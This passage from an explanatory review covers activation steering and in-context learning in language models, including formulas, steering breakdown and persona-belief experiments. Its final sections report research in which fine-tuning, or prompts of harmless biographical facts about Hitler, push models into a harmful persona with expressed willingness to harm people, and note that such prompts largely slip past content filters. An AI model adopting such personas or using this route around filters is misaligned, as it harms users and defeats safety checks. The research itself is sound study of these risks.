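where $r$ is the log-odds without steering and $\nu(m)$ is the accumulated shift. The paper states the result with the function tanh, which is the sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. The slope of $\nu$ at any strength is the average $M$ of the concept's tokens minus the average $M$ of the others. If that gap were constant, $\nu(m)$ would be exactly $a\,m$. In the example, the gap is 2.2 at the start and approaches 3, so the log-odds gain 2.2 units in the first step and 2.8 in the fourth. The two derivations thus agree on an S-shaped curve, but in this one the slope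 can drift, and a tipping point calculated from the slope near zero would be slightly wrong.

Steering can also change the probability of concepts other than the target. In the simplified model, a concept whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest $M$ disappears from the output at large strengths in either direction. An earlier theory by Park, Choe and Veitch predicted that such concepts would keep their probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions, including the earlier theory's requirement that concept directions be orthogonal. In real models, steering can change concepts that overlap with the target while leaving nearly orthogonal ones unchanged.

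### What steering costs

For small strengths, the rise in cross-entropy is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(m)\approx\frac{m^2}{2}\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that may follow it. There is no term in $m$ alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, and the curve is flat there. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage, while the shift in log-odds only doubles. A vector that treats tokens very differently does more damage at a given strength than one that treats them alike.

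The quadratic rule holds only near zero. In the four-word example, the cost goes on rising for as long as $m$ does, but in a transformer it has to level off. The reason is normalisation: before each attention and feed-forward step, and again before computing the scores, a transformer rescales its activations to a standard length. Steering at a middle layer produces the final scores

$$y(m)=\mathrm{Norm}\big(h+m\,d+R(m)\big)\,W^{\top},$$

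where $h$ is the activation before steering, $R(m)$ is everything that later layers add and $W$ is the matrix that produces the scores. Later layers work on rescaled inputs, so $R(m)$ cannot grow beyond a fixed bound. As $m$ increases, $m\,d$ swamps the other two terms, and the scores approach $\mathrm{Norm}(d)\,W^{\top}$. The prompt has dropped out of the formula. A model steered hard enough gives the same next-token probabilities whatever anyone asks it.

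### A test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. They built vectors for twelve concepts: eight character traits (such as joy, evil and lying), three topics (mathematics, coding and medicine) and sycophancy. To build each one, they usually compared 500 generated texts that expressed the concept with 500 texts the model produced from an empty prompt. They added the vector at every position of the prompt.

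The researchers estimated how often a concept appeared by sampling 32 replies to each of twelve prompts at every strength. A judge model, Gemma 3 12B, labelled each reply as showing the concept or not, giving 384 labels per strength. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped, and the researchers described the prediction as "more often true than false".

The exceptions included steering at early layers, which gave erratic curves, and steering towards lying, which gave less clean curves than joy. Llama 2 also behaved less consistently than other models. In some cases, a full stop or a dash was the most probable token over a range of strengths, so the replies degenerated before the concept's words became the most probable. Other curves rose, dipped and rose again because of errors by the judge. When the researchers steered the smallest Gemma 3 towards evil, the first replies to change contained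 words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction, with examples of what should not count, removed most of the false early rise.

The original instruction was also permissive because any word linked to the concept was enough for a positive label, even in a sentence that made no sense. A score near 1 at high strength therefore shows that the output is full of the concept's vocabulary, though it may be gibberish. The score is much weaker evidence that the model behaves in an evil or joyful way.

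The other predictions were more accurate. Most concept-related tokens showed the predicted rise and fall, and a few dominated at large strengths. At a strength of 200 with the vector for joy, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The theory also predicts that the dominant tokens will be those with the highest $M$. This was true for steering at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers. So the simplified model captures the pattern in a deep network but doesn't identify which tokens will dominate.

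In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero steering, rose as steering got stronger in either direction, and levelled off at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell with stronger steering towards evil. The main patterns held when the researchers built the steering vectors from only ten pairs of prompts.

### Where the output breaks down

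Steering thus has two thresholds, the tipping point and a breakdown point beyond which the output is unusable. Neither derivation guarantees that the tipping point comes first. If a prompt has very negative starting log-odds, or a vector has a small $a$, the output may break down before steering reaches the tipping point.

In several experiments, strong steering made responses less coherent. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered the Big Five personality traits and found that responses stayed coherent up to a strength of 0.4 in either direction but turned into gibberish beyond it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas. Scores for the intended trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily towards zero. A minority of behaviours, mostly format and style, kept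 improving with stronger steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, cross-entropy rose and a judge model's coherence scores fell at high strengths of uniform steering.

The persona questions of Bigelow and colleagues have one-word answers, so breakdown looks different there. At large steering strengths in either direction, the probability of the persona's answer went to 0.5, even when the prompt contained a great many examples. This would be expected if the output no longer depended on the prompt. The model would then give the same probabilities of Yes and No for every question, and since the persona answers Yes to exactly half of them, the average probability of the persona's answer would be 0.5 whatever those probabilities were. Someone who tested only a very large strength could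 wrongly conclude that the vector has no effect. The strength at which breakdown occurs differs between personas.

In *Why Steering Works* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Alibaba separately measured how steering affects a model's preference for a concept and its ability to produce a valid reply, which they call utility. They gave a model a request and two prewritten replies, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They assumed that the probability of each reply is the probability of completing the task properly times the probability of taking that side. The log of the ratio of the two replies' probabilities then measures preference, because the task factor cancels. The sum of the probabilities measures utility.

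In 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the preference log-odds rose linearly at first as steering strength grew, then bent in a transitional range and levelled off in what the researchers call the convergence range. Utility was highest near zero strength, declined as the strength grew in either direction, and eventually stabilised. Scaling small weight changes up and down in the same way produced curves of much the same shape.

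To describe the whole curve, Xu and colleagues multiplied the linear formula by a decay factor:

$$L(m)=(a\,m+\beta)\,D(m)+b_0,\qquad D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{\lambda}\right)^{-k}.$$

The factor $D$ represents how well the later layers can still process the activation. It is near 1 when the activation resembles those from training, and shrinks as steering moves it further away. The constants $m_0$, λ and $k$ set where the decay starts, how wide the safe range is and how fast $D$ falls outside it. With $a=3$, λ = 4, $k=1$ and the other constants at zero, strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 shift the log-odds by 1.4, 2.4, 3.0, 2.4 and 1.4. Without $D$, the shifts would be 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24. If this model's unsteered log-odds were −4, no strength would bring it to the tipping point.

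The formula fitted most of the measured preference curves with an $R^2$ above 0.95. This is limited evidence for the formula, because it has up to nine adjustable numbers to match a smooth curve, including separate decay constants for positive and negative strengths. When the researchers refitted it to test questions, the $R^2$ of one fit fell to 0.70. The good fits show that preference and utility follow regular curves, but another mechanism that produced the same shape would fit as well. The utility measure also counts a perfectly good review against the model if it differs from both prepared replies.

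Xu and colleagues sometimes found that steering slightly in one direction increased utility. The cross-entropy formula rules this out for a perfectly trained model. But a real model is not perfectly trained for every task, and its unsteered activation may not be the best one for the replies in question.

The quality of the vector also matters. On the psychopathy questions, a difference-of-means vector raised the Gemma model's accuracy at giving the persona's answers from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent, while vectors trained using the same questions reached 97 to 99 per cent. The researchers' own training method, SPLIT, rewards a larger preference for the concept and penalises any loss of probability on both replies. This is in effect an attempt to raise the steering strength at which the model breaks down.

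### One number, two effects

The strength $m$ is hard to interpret partly because adding a vector changes an activation in two ways at once. It turns the activation towards the concept and it changes its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these effects. Let $r$ be the length (or norm) of an activation and $c$ the cosine of its angle to a steering direction of length one. After steering with strength $m$,

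$$r'=\sqrt{r^2+2rcm+m^2},\qquad c'=\frac{rc+m}{r'}.$$

The table shows this for an activation of length 10 that starts at right angles to the steering direction. The last column shows how much of the rest of the activation, including the prompt's content, remains after the activation is rescaled to length one.

| Strength m | New length | Cosine with the concept | What remains of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
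| 0 | 10.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 41.2 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

At low steering strengths, the cosine between the activation and the steering direction grows in proportion to the strength, and the rest of the activation barely shrinks. At higher strengths, the cosine has little room left to grow, but the rest keeps shrinking. Since the model rescales activations before using them, a readout that is linear in the cosine would give log-odds that rise in a straight line, bend and level off. Geometry alone could therefore produce something like the three ranges that Xu and colleagues found. It would not produce the range of small strengths with almost no effect that the rival account based on plateaus predicts.

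Aparin and Gaintseva found that information about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity lies in the direction of a model's activations rather than their length. They trained linear classifiers to detect these concepts from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers performed almost as well when every activation was scaled to the same length, but close to chance when they received only the length.

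The length of the steered activations affects whether the output stays fluent. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed cosine with the concept and varied only their length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activations 20 per cent longer than the originals reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered task changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Normalisation does not cancel this effect, because later layers add their outputs to the unnormalised activation and so change a longer one proportionally less. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the extra length leaves room for other information alongside the concept, but they did not test this explanation separately.

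They also found that ordinary steering, which lets activations grow longer, often did less damage at high strengths than rotation to the same angle at constant length. Yet shrinking activations back to their original length after a fixed addition made little difference. Part of the damage depends on how evenly a method turns the activations of different tokens. A fixed strength turns a short activation further than a long one. If an activation starts perpendicular to the steering direction, a push of 10 raises its cosine with that direction to 0.71 if its length is 10, but only to 0.45 if its length is 20. Lengths vary more in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen models, so a single value of $m$ produces a wider range of angles in Gemma, and some tokens may pass the breakdown point before others reach the tipping point.

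## Examples and steering together: the main experiment

Examples in the prompt add $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ to the log-odds of a persona's answer, and steering adds $a\,m$. Bigelow and colleagues propose that when an experimenter uses both at once, the two amounts simply add up:

$$L=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},\qquad p=\sigma(L).$$

This claim is stronger than either half alone. No term contains both $m$ and $N$, so one number, $a$, has to describe the effect of steering at every prompt length.

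Setting $L$ to zero and solving for $N$ gives the crossing point at each steering strength:

$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

A positive $m$ brings the crossing point forward and a negative $m$ delays it. The expression applies only while $a\,m+b$ is negative. Once it is positive, steering alone makes the persona's answer more probable, so an empty prompt is already past the tipping point.

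### Two controls, one boundary

The table gives the probability of the persona's answer for the invented values used earlier ($b=-6$, $\gamma=1.2$, $\alpha=0.4$), assuming each unit of steering strength adds $a=1.5$ to the log-odds.

| Steering strength m | 0 examples | 5 examples | 12 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples | Crossing point N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 21 |
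| 0 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |

Each step down a column adds 1.5 to the log-odds. With 12 examples in the prompt, three steps take the model from rarely giving the persona's answer to nearly always giving it. With no examples, the same three steps raise the probability by only 0.05, and with 40 examples by 0.03.

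Testing one intervention at a time can therefore miss the combined effect. On an empty prompt, the vector at $m=1$ gives a probability of 0.01, so a tester might reasonably conclude that it is harmless. With the 12 examples and no steering, the model still favours its usual answer. Using the vector and the examples together raises the probability to 0.70.

We can draw the whole table as a map, with the number of examples along one axis, steering strength along the other, and colour showing the probability at each point. The curve $N^*(m)$ divides the map into a region where the model answers as itself and one where it answers as the persona. Small changes to the prompt or the vector make a difference near this boundary, but even quite large ones have little effect deep inside either region. The probability changes gradually across the boundary. At $m=0$, it rises from 0.1 at about 7 examples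 to 0.9 at about 25.

The boundary is curved because later examples count for less. If we measure the prompt by $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$, the log-odds become linear in both controls and the boundary becomes a straight line. The curvature also sets an exchange rate between the two. Differentiating $N^*$ shows that one unit of steering replaces about

$$\frac{a}{\gamma(1-\alpha)}\,(N^*)^{\alpha}$$

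examples. In the invented case this is about 6 examples at a crossing point of 15, but 13 for a more strongly suppressed persona with a crossing point of 100. A vector therefore saves the most examples on the behaviours that would otherwise need the most.

### The design

In the March 2026 version of their paper, which preceded their ICML presentation, Bigelow and colleagues test the formula mainly on the three harmful and two nihilistic personas already mentioned, each with its own dataset of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They chose behaviours that a model seldom shows by default but can imitate almost perfectly within 128 examples, so that each curve would include its slow start, steep part and plateau. This is a sensible way to measure a curve, but it means we can't tell from these five datasets how many behaviours follow one.

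Before the main experiment, the researchers chose where to steer by testing every second layer at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. One layer stood out in each model: layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, layer 14 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and layer 20 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

They then measured behaviour at every combination of 25 example counts and 33 steering strengths. The example counts were every whole number up to 8, then wider steps up to 128. The steering strengths ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 5 and 10 added in both directions. For each of the 825 combinations they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a random question, giving 82,500 prompts for each persona and model. To make this feasible they stored each weight in only 4 bits, so the models they measured are slightly less precise copies of the released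 ones.

For each persona and model, the researchers averaged the 100 probabilities at every setting and fitted $a$, $b$, γ and α to the averages. The fit used 29 of the 33 steering strengths, presumably leaving out 5 and 10 in each direction, where the effect of steering is no longer linear. This left 725 averages for fitting the four parameters.

To test the fit on data it had not used, they ran ten-fold cross-validation. They split the 29 strengths into ten groups of neighbouring values, nine with three strengths and one with two, and predicted each group from a fit to the other nine. The correlations below compare these held-out predictions with the models' actual behaviour.

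| Test | Correlation for behaviour | Correlation for N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | |
| Personas that start out likely | 0.87 | |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | |

### What the results add

The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, began to answer as the persona after only a few examples, whereas the smaller models often needed more. The same formula fitted it equally well, so greater size moved the boundary without changing its general shape, at least between these two Llama models. A model could cross the boundary early because it has a higher starting point $b$ or because it gains more evidence from each example, and we can't tell which from the crossing point alone.

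The model gives some personas' answers fairly often without any intervention. These personas include an interest in science, an interest in music and a desire to create allies, and the formula should hold for them with a higher $b$. Steering produced response curves of the expected shape, but the correlation fell to 0.87. Part of the drop may be statistical, because the probability of a behaviour that starts high has less room to vary, so errors of the same size lower the correlation more. The formula may also describe these behaviours less well, and a single correlation can't separate the two explanations.

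The sentiment test matters because it involves no persona. The model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt rotate the three labels, so that each word stands for a different sentiment. The steering vector is the difference between average activations under the rotated labels and under the normal ones. The model has to give up a well-learned mapping, which took far more examples than adopting a persona. The formula still predicted how often the model gave the rotated label. Although there are three labels, the theory needs only two concepts, the usual labelling and the rotated one.

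A separate group, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), tested the in-context half of the formula on a different kind of prompt, which contains biographical facts that suggest an identity. Their paper, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, reports that this half of the formula fits the rate at which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes on that identity, with a boundary near six facts.

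In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, narcissism needed more examples to cross over than the other four original personas did. It also responded less to weak steering and withstood stronger steering before the output broke down. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker signal for this concept, which would make both examples and steering less effective. A short steering vector could explain the weak response and the late breakdown, since $m$ multiplies the vector's length. But that length doesn't affect how many examples an unsteered model needs, so it can't be the whole explanation.

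### How demanding the test was

The best evidence for the additive formula is that it fits closely with only four numbers. If steering could alter a learning curve in any way, each of the 29 strengths would need its own $b$, γ and α, or 87 numbers in all. A vector that worked only on short prompts, or that multiplied the value of every example, would have left a pattern of errors across the map that no choice of four numbers could remove. The close fits make large effects of that kind unlikely for these personas, over the range of strengths in the fit.

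The held-out predictions were easier than they sound, though. Of the 29 strengths, 21 lie between −1 and 1, spaced 0.1 apart, so leaving out three neighbours there opens a gap of 0.4 between measured curves. In the invented example, a straight line across that gap misses the true probability by less than 0.005, without using any theory of beliefs or evidence. The groups at the two ends of the range were harder because the formula had to extrapolate, but the published correlations pool them with the rest. A score for plain interpolation would show how much of the 0.98 is due to the theory.

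The researchers also never held out a value of $N$. Every fit used curves that ran to 128 examples, well past the crossing point. The experiment therefore shows that the formula can fill in the curve for an untried steering strength, but not that someone who had measured only the first five examples could have predicted a switch at the fifteenth. That second kind of prediction is more useful for safety.

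The fitted values also don't carry over from one case to another, although the form of the equation does. The researchers fitted $a$, $b$, γ and α separately for every persona in every model. The values for psychopathy in Llama can't be used to predict narcissism in Llama or psychopathy in Gemma, so each new behaviour or model needs its own measurements before the equation gives a crossing point.

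Correlation can also be high when the predicted boundary is far from the true one. Long stretches of each curve are flat, near 0 or 1, and any S-shaped curve will match them. Suppose the true curve is the row for $m=0$ in the invented example and the prediction is the row for $m=-1$. The prediction places the crossing point at 21 examples instead of 15, an error of more than 40 per cent. Yet the two curves correlate at 0.97 across the 25 prompt lengths in the experiment.

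The correlations for $N^*$ are more informative because they compare predicted and true crossing points directly, but they have a similar weakness. Predictions that were all exactly 50 per cent too late would correlate perfectly with the true crossing points. The two measures can also differ in practice. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.98 for behaviour and only 0.91 for the crossing point. An average error in numbers of examples would be more useful to anyone deciding how long a prompt can safely be.

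### The average prompt and the single prompt

These results all concern averages over 100 prompts. In the derivation, steering adds the same $a\,m$ to the log-odds of each individual prompt, which can be tested directly.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured the shift for each prompt separately. They used the same difference-of-means method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with 36 datasets from the collection that supplied the persona questions. For each dataset they built a vector from 250 questions, added it at strength 1 and recorded the change in score difference on 500 other questions. The score difference is the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the answer that does not. With two answers this is the log-odds, so under the additive rule it must change by the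 same amount for every prompt.

The changes varied widely, and for about a third of all prompts the vector made the intended behaviour less probable. This share ranged from 3 per cent in the most reliable dataset to 50 per cent in the least reliable. On average, all seven ways of constructing the vector still had a positive effect. According to the longer account in Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the 36 datasets include narcissism and interest in science, two of the behaviours in the belief experiment.

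To see how such variation affects an average, suppose a set of prompts all start at log-odds of 0. Each unit of strength $m$ adds 3 to the log-odds for two thirds of the prompts and subtracts 1.5 for the rest, so the average shift is 1.5 per unit. If every prompt shifted by that average, the probability would be 0.82 at $m=1$ and 0.95 at $m=2$. In the mixed set, the average probability is 0.70 at $m=1$ and 0.68 at $m=2$. It approaches two thirds as $m$ increases further, because the probability falls towards zero for a third of the prompts.

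The formula has no such ceiling. Since it fits the persona data well, the vectors in the belief experiment probably pushed far fewer prompts the wrong way than vectors did in a typical dataset from Braun and colleagues. This is plausible because the experimenters chose concepts they expected to respond to steering. If they had chosen concepts for which steering pushed many prompts the wrong way, the averages would have followed a different curve, and $a$ would have had no clear meaning.

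Braun and colleagues found two signs, both checkable before any steering, that separate reliable datasets from unreliable ones. The first is whether the individual differences between paired activations point in roughly the same direction as their average. They did in the most steerable datasets, but in the least steerable ones they were scattered, some at right angles to the steering vector. The second is whether the activations for the two kinds of answer form separate clusters along the steering direction or overlap. Braun concludes in the thesis that steering becomes unreliable when one straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

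So the persona data support a shift that, averaged over prompts, is the same at every prompt length, but they don't establish that the shift is the same for every prompt.

### Where the additive rule fails

The formula fails at steering strengths beyond the fitted range, and more data would not fix it. With the invented values and $m=10$, it gives a probability of almost 1 for the persona's answer at every prompt length, whereas the measured averages fell back towards 0.5. A complete map would therefore have a third region at each end of the steering axis, where the answer depends on neither the persona nor the examples. The two-region map covers only the middle of that axis. Bigelow and colleagues chose this range for the main analysis because behaviour changes steadily there, so the reported correlations apply only where the formula works.

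Steering had no clear effect at most layers or in Phi-4-mini. In these cases, $a$ is close to zero in the formula and the boundary does not move with $m$.

Failures like this are also common with other techniques. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. These methods work differently from adding a difference of means, so the results don't directly test the additive rule. But they suggest that success in a few models, such as the four in the belief experiment, is weak grounds for expecting success in another.

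The type of behaviour matters too. All five main personas are traits or attitudes, which steering tends to handle best. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly ahead of the 87.9 a Llama model scored when the prompt simply described the trait. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. One likely reason is that imitating a public figure requires facts as well as a disposition, and steering in one direction can't supply facts that the prompt hasn't led the model to retrieve. For such a target, examples and steering would not be interchangeable in the way the formula assumes.

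More examples do not always help either, although under the formula with a positive γ they can never lower the score. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number of examples from 0 to 16. For broadly defined targets, the first few examples gave most of the benefit and further ones added little. For narrowly defined targets, extra examples helped less and sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the model picked up accidental features of their wording. The persona prompts avoid this problem because every example supports the same broad concept.

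### One belief or several directions

The formula is based on the idea that examples and steering change the same internal quantity, the model's belief in the persona. An exploratory test by Bigelow and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this idea. They normally built the psychopathy vector from single questions with no preceding examples. In this test they rebuilt it from prompts that already contained examples, scaled the new vectors to the original length, and steered with them. The new vectors had less effect than the original. Adding the first example changed the vector's direction abruptly, and adding more changed it only slowly. The researchers call the result counter-intuitive and do not explain it.

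Braun and colleagues found something similar. They built vectors for the same behaviour from the same questions, varying only whether the prompt included instructions, examples or a ready-made answer. The cosine between pairs of these vectors ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07 (nearly a right angle), yet they steered about equally well. Apparently, several quite different directions can shift the same answer. The formula still holds, because it depends only on the size of the effect, $a$. But the result weakens the case that a single direction is the model's representation of the persona.

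Work on concepts with more than two values suggests that models often represent them along a curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one came close to the true distribution, so the researchers could read off the centre and spread it had inferred. They then built a steering vector from the average activations for lists centred on 300 and on 700, and added half of it to activations for lists centred on 300. If beliefs lay along a straight line, this would move the centre to 500 and leave the spread unchanged. The centre did move to 500, but the distribution became much too wide, because activations for intermediate centres lie on a curved path and steering in a straight line moved the activations off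 it.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found the same problem with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average activations for the seven days form a loop in calendar order. They steered from one day to another in 50 small steps. When they followed the loop, probability passed smoothly through the days in between. When they steered in a straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and around the midpoint of some paths, words unrelated to the task became more probable than any single answer. For questions about people's ages, the correlation between distances among activations and distances among the model's answers was 0.999 when they measured activation distances along the curve and 0.36 when they measured them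 in a straight line.

A test whose only answers are Yes and No can't reveal these distortions, because probability can't shift to a third answer and there is no spread to widen. The linear effect that Bigelow and colleagues measured between strengths of −1 and 1 may be a short part of a longer curve, close enough to straight in that range for the arithmetic to work. In the study of stories, which tracked six emotions at once, Bigelow and colleagues found that steering towards one emotion bent the story's whole path through the space of ratings, and that the positions of the emotions in that space helped to predict how. With that many concepts, a single crossing point no longer describes the change, because the model can shift from its starting behaviour to any of several others.

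## Persona shifts from a few harmless facts, and fine-tuning as a third control

In the experiments so far, every example in the prompt showed the behaviour under test, so a model read twenty of the persona's answers and then had to produce another. Berczi, Kim and colleagues instead filled the prompt with harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, covering his birthplace ("I was born in Austria near the German border"), favourite music and daily habits, and then asked about something else. No single answer identifies him, but hardly anyone else fits all of them.

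The idea came from research on fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues had found that training on narrow data can change a model's behaviour far beyond the data's subject, which is known as weird generalisation. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts one case, in which they trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names and it began to act as if it came from that century. Emergent misalignment is a related and more alarming effect. After training on insecure computer code, OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed a willingness to harm people in answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues produced similar misalignment without training, by putting narrow examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues also did without training, but used harmless facts instead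 of examples of bad behaviour.

### From six facts to a new identity

The researchers measured identity and alignment as they varied the number of facts. For identity, they asked for the model's name, birthplace, year of birth and parents' names, and a judge model marked whether each answer matched Hitler's. For alignment, they asked five open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and the judge scored each answer from 0 to 100. They asked every question 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation, which gave 100 responses per measurement at each number of facts.

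In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of matching identity answers rose along an S-shaped curve, passing 50 per cent at about 6 facts and nearly reaching 100 per cent by 15. The alignment score fell over the same range, from about 92 to 53. At 32 facts it was only 20 to 30, so the 53 presumably comes from a shorter prompt. The facts expressed no moral or political views, so those had to come from the model's training.

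GPT-4.1 behaved similarly at first, but its identity score levelled off at around 90 per cent and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. The formula can fit that plateau only with a ceiling like the one Kowalyshyn and colleagues added. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three open models.

How easily a model shifts also depends on the persona, and neither GPT-4.1 nor Llama is easier to shift in every case. The researchers tried facts about the Terminator, who is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. With prompts set in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses 44 per cent of the time after one example and levelled off at 70 to 79 per cent, while Llama reached only about 30 per cent by 32 examples. With prompts set in 1995, both stayed between 2 and 8 per cent.

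The fall in alignment depends heavily on the choice of questions. On a broader set of 38, Llama's average fell from about 91 to 74, less than half the fall on the original five. Answers to many of the added questions, particularly those about AI and society, were much the same with or without the persona.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec have since extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. The rate at which models adopted the persona's identity again followed an S-shaped curve, crossing one half within 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but those given harmful personas voiced the persona's characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80 per cent. The answers therefore depend on whose biography is in the prompt, and long biographical prompts don't simply wear down a model's safety training. Content filters flagged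 only 3 per cent of the biographical prompts, compared with 24 to 33 per cent for an equivalent direct instruction.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a much slower rise with the same Llama model: 10 per cent at 6 facts, 25 per cent at 10 and 50 per cent at 32. These are averages over 15 personas, including obscure figures and five generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. The more famous figures reached 80 to 100 per cent, while the more obscure ones stayed at zero. Hardly any individual persona crosses 50 per cent near 32 facts, as the average does.

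### Evidence about a person, or a cue to play a part

On the Bayesian account, the facts support a broad concept because one person's life explains all of them. The alternative explanation requires a separate exception to the assistant's usual answers for each fact. A few facts should therefore be enough to shift the model to the persona of a well-known figure, as long as it learned a coherent picture of that figure in training.

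The model may also simply be playing a role that the prompt hints at. In the comments on *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a reader described putting the questions and answers into a single user message. With 15 facts, Llama's responses often discussed the facts as an observer would and noted that someone seemed to be piecing together a profile. The researchers replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction through prompts is "largely role-play". This is consistent with the formula, which describes only how a model acts, but it shows that the number of facts alone doesn't determine how much evidence they add.

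*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the effect of harmful examples also depends on how they are presented. In susceptible models, broad misalignment rose when the prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. The same text can therefore have a much larger effect as the model's own earlier turns than as a quoted document.

A further experiment by Berczi and colleagues shows that a single running total of the evidence can't fully explain the model's behaviour. They mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, such as a statement that an AI has no birthplace, and put marker tags around only the Hitler facts. The model answered as Hitler nearly every time when the final question also had tags, but stayed closer to the assistant persona when it didn't. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the pattern.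 The mixture of evidence was the same for both questions, so the model must have weighted it according to the tags.

### Fine-tuning as a term in the log-odds

Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and examples both add to the log-odds of a persona:

$$L=b+\Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}}+\Delta_{\text{prompt}}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting point before either intervention. Training on a persona's facts makes the second term positive, and facts in the prompt do the same for the third. Ordinary assistant answers in the prompt, which are evidence against the persona, should make the third term negative. If the proposal is right, these answers can cancel the effect of fine-tuning, as long as there hasn't been too much of it.

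The researchers tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 Hitler facts for five epochs, or passes through the data. They then filled the prompt with assistant answers that served as evidence against the Hitler persona, such as one saying that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. After two epochs, the model identified as Hitler 71 per cent of the time, and adding these answers recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler 99 per cent of the time, and the same answers recovered only 14 per cent.

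They describe the later models as having "crystallised", but the counter-evidence may be as strong as before. Suppose it always subtracts 2.5 from the log-odds, and alignment recovers in proportion to the fall in the persona's probability.

| | After two epochs | After five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Persona's probability before counter-evidence | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Log-odds | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Log-odds after subtracting 2.5 | −1.6 | 2.1 |
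| Persona's probability afterwards | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Share of the persona's probability removed | 76% | 10% |

The last row, which uses the same push in both columns, is close to the measured 68 and 14 per cent, as one would expect if fine-tuning had shifted the prior. This is weak confirmation, because an observed 99 per cent in 100 responses is compatible with true rates from about 95 to 99.8 per cent, or 2.9 to 6.2 in log-odds. The true push after five epochs could therefore be much smaller or much larger than 2.5.

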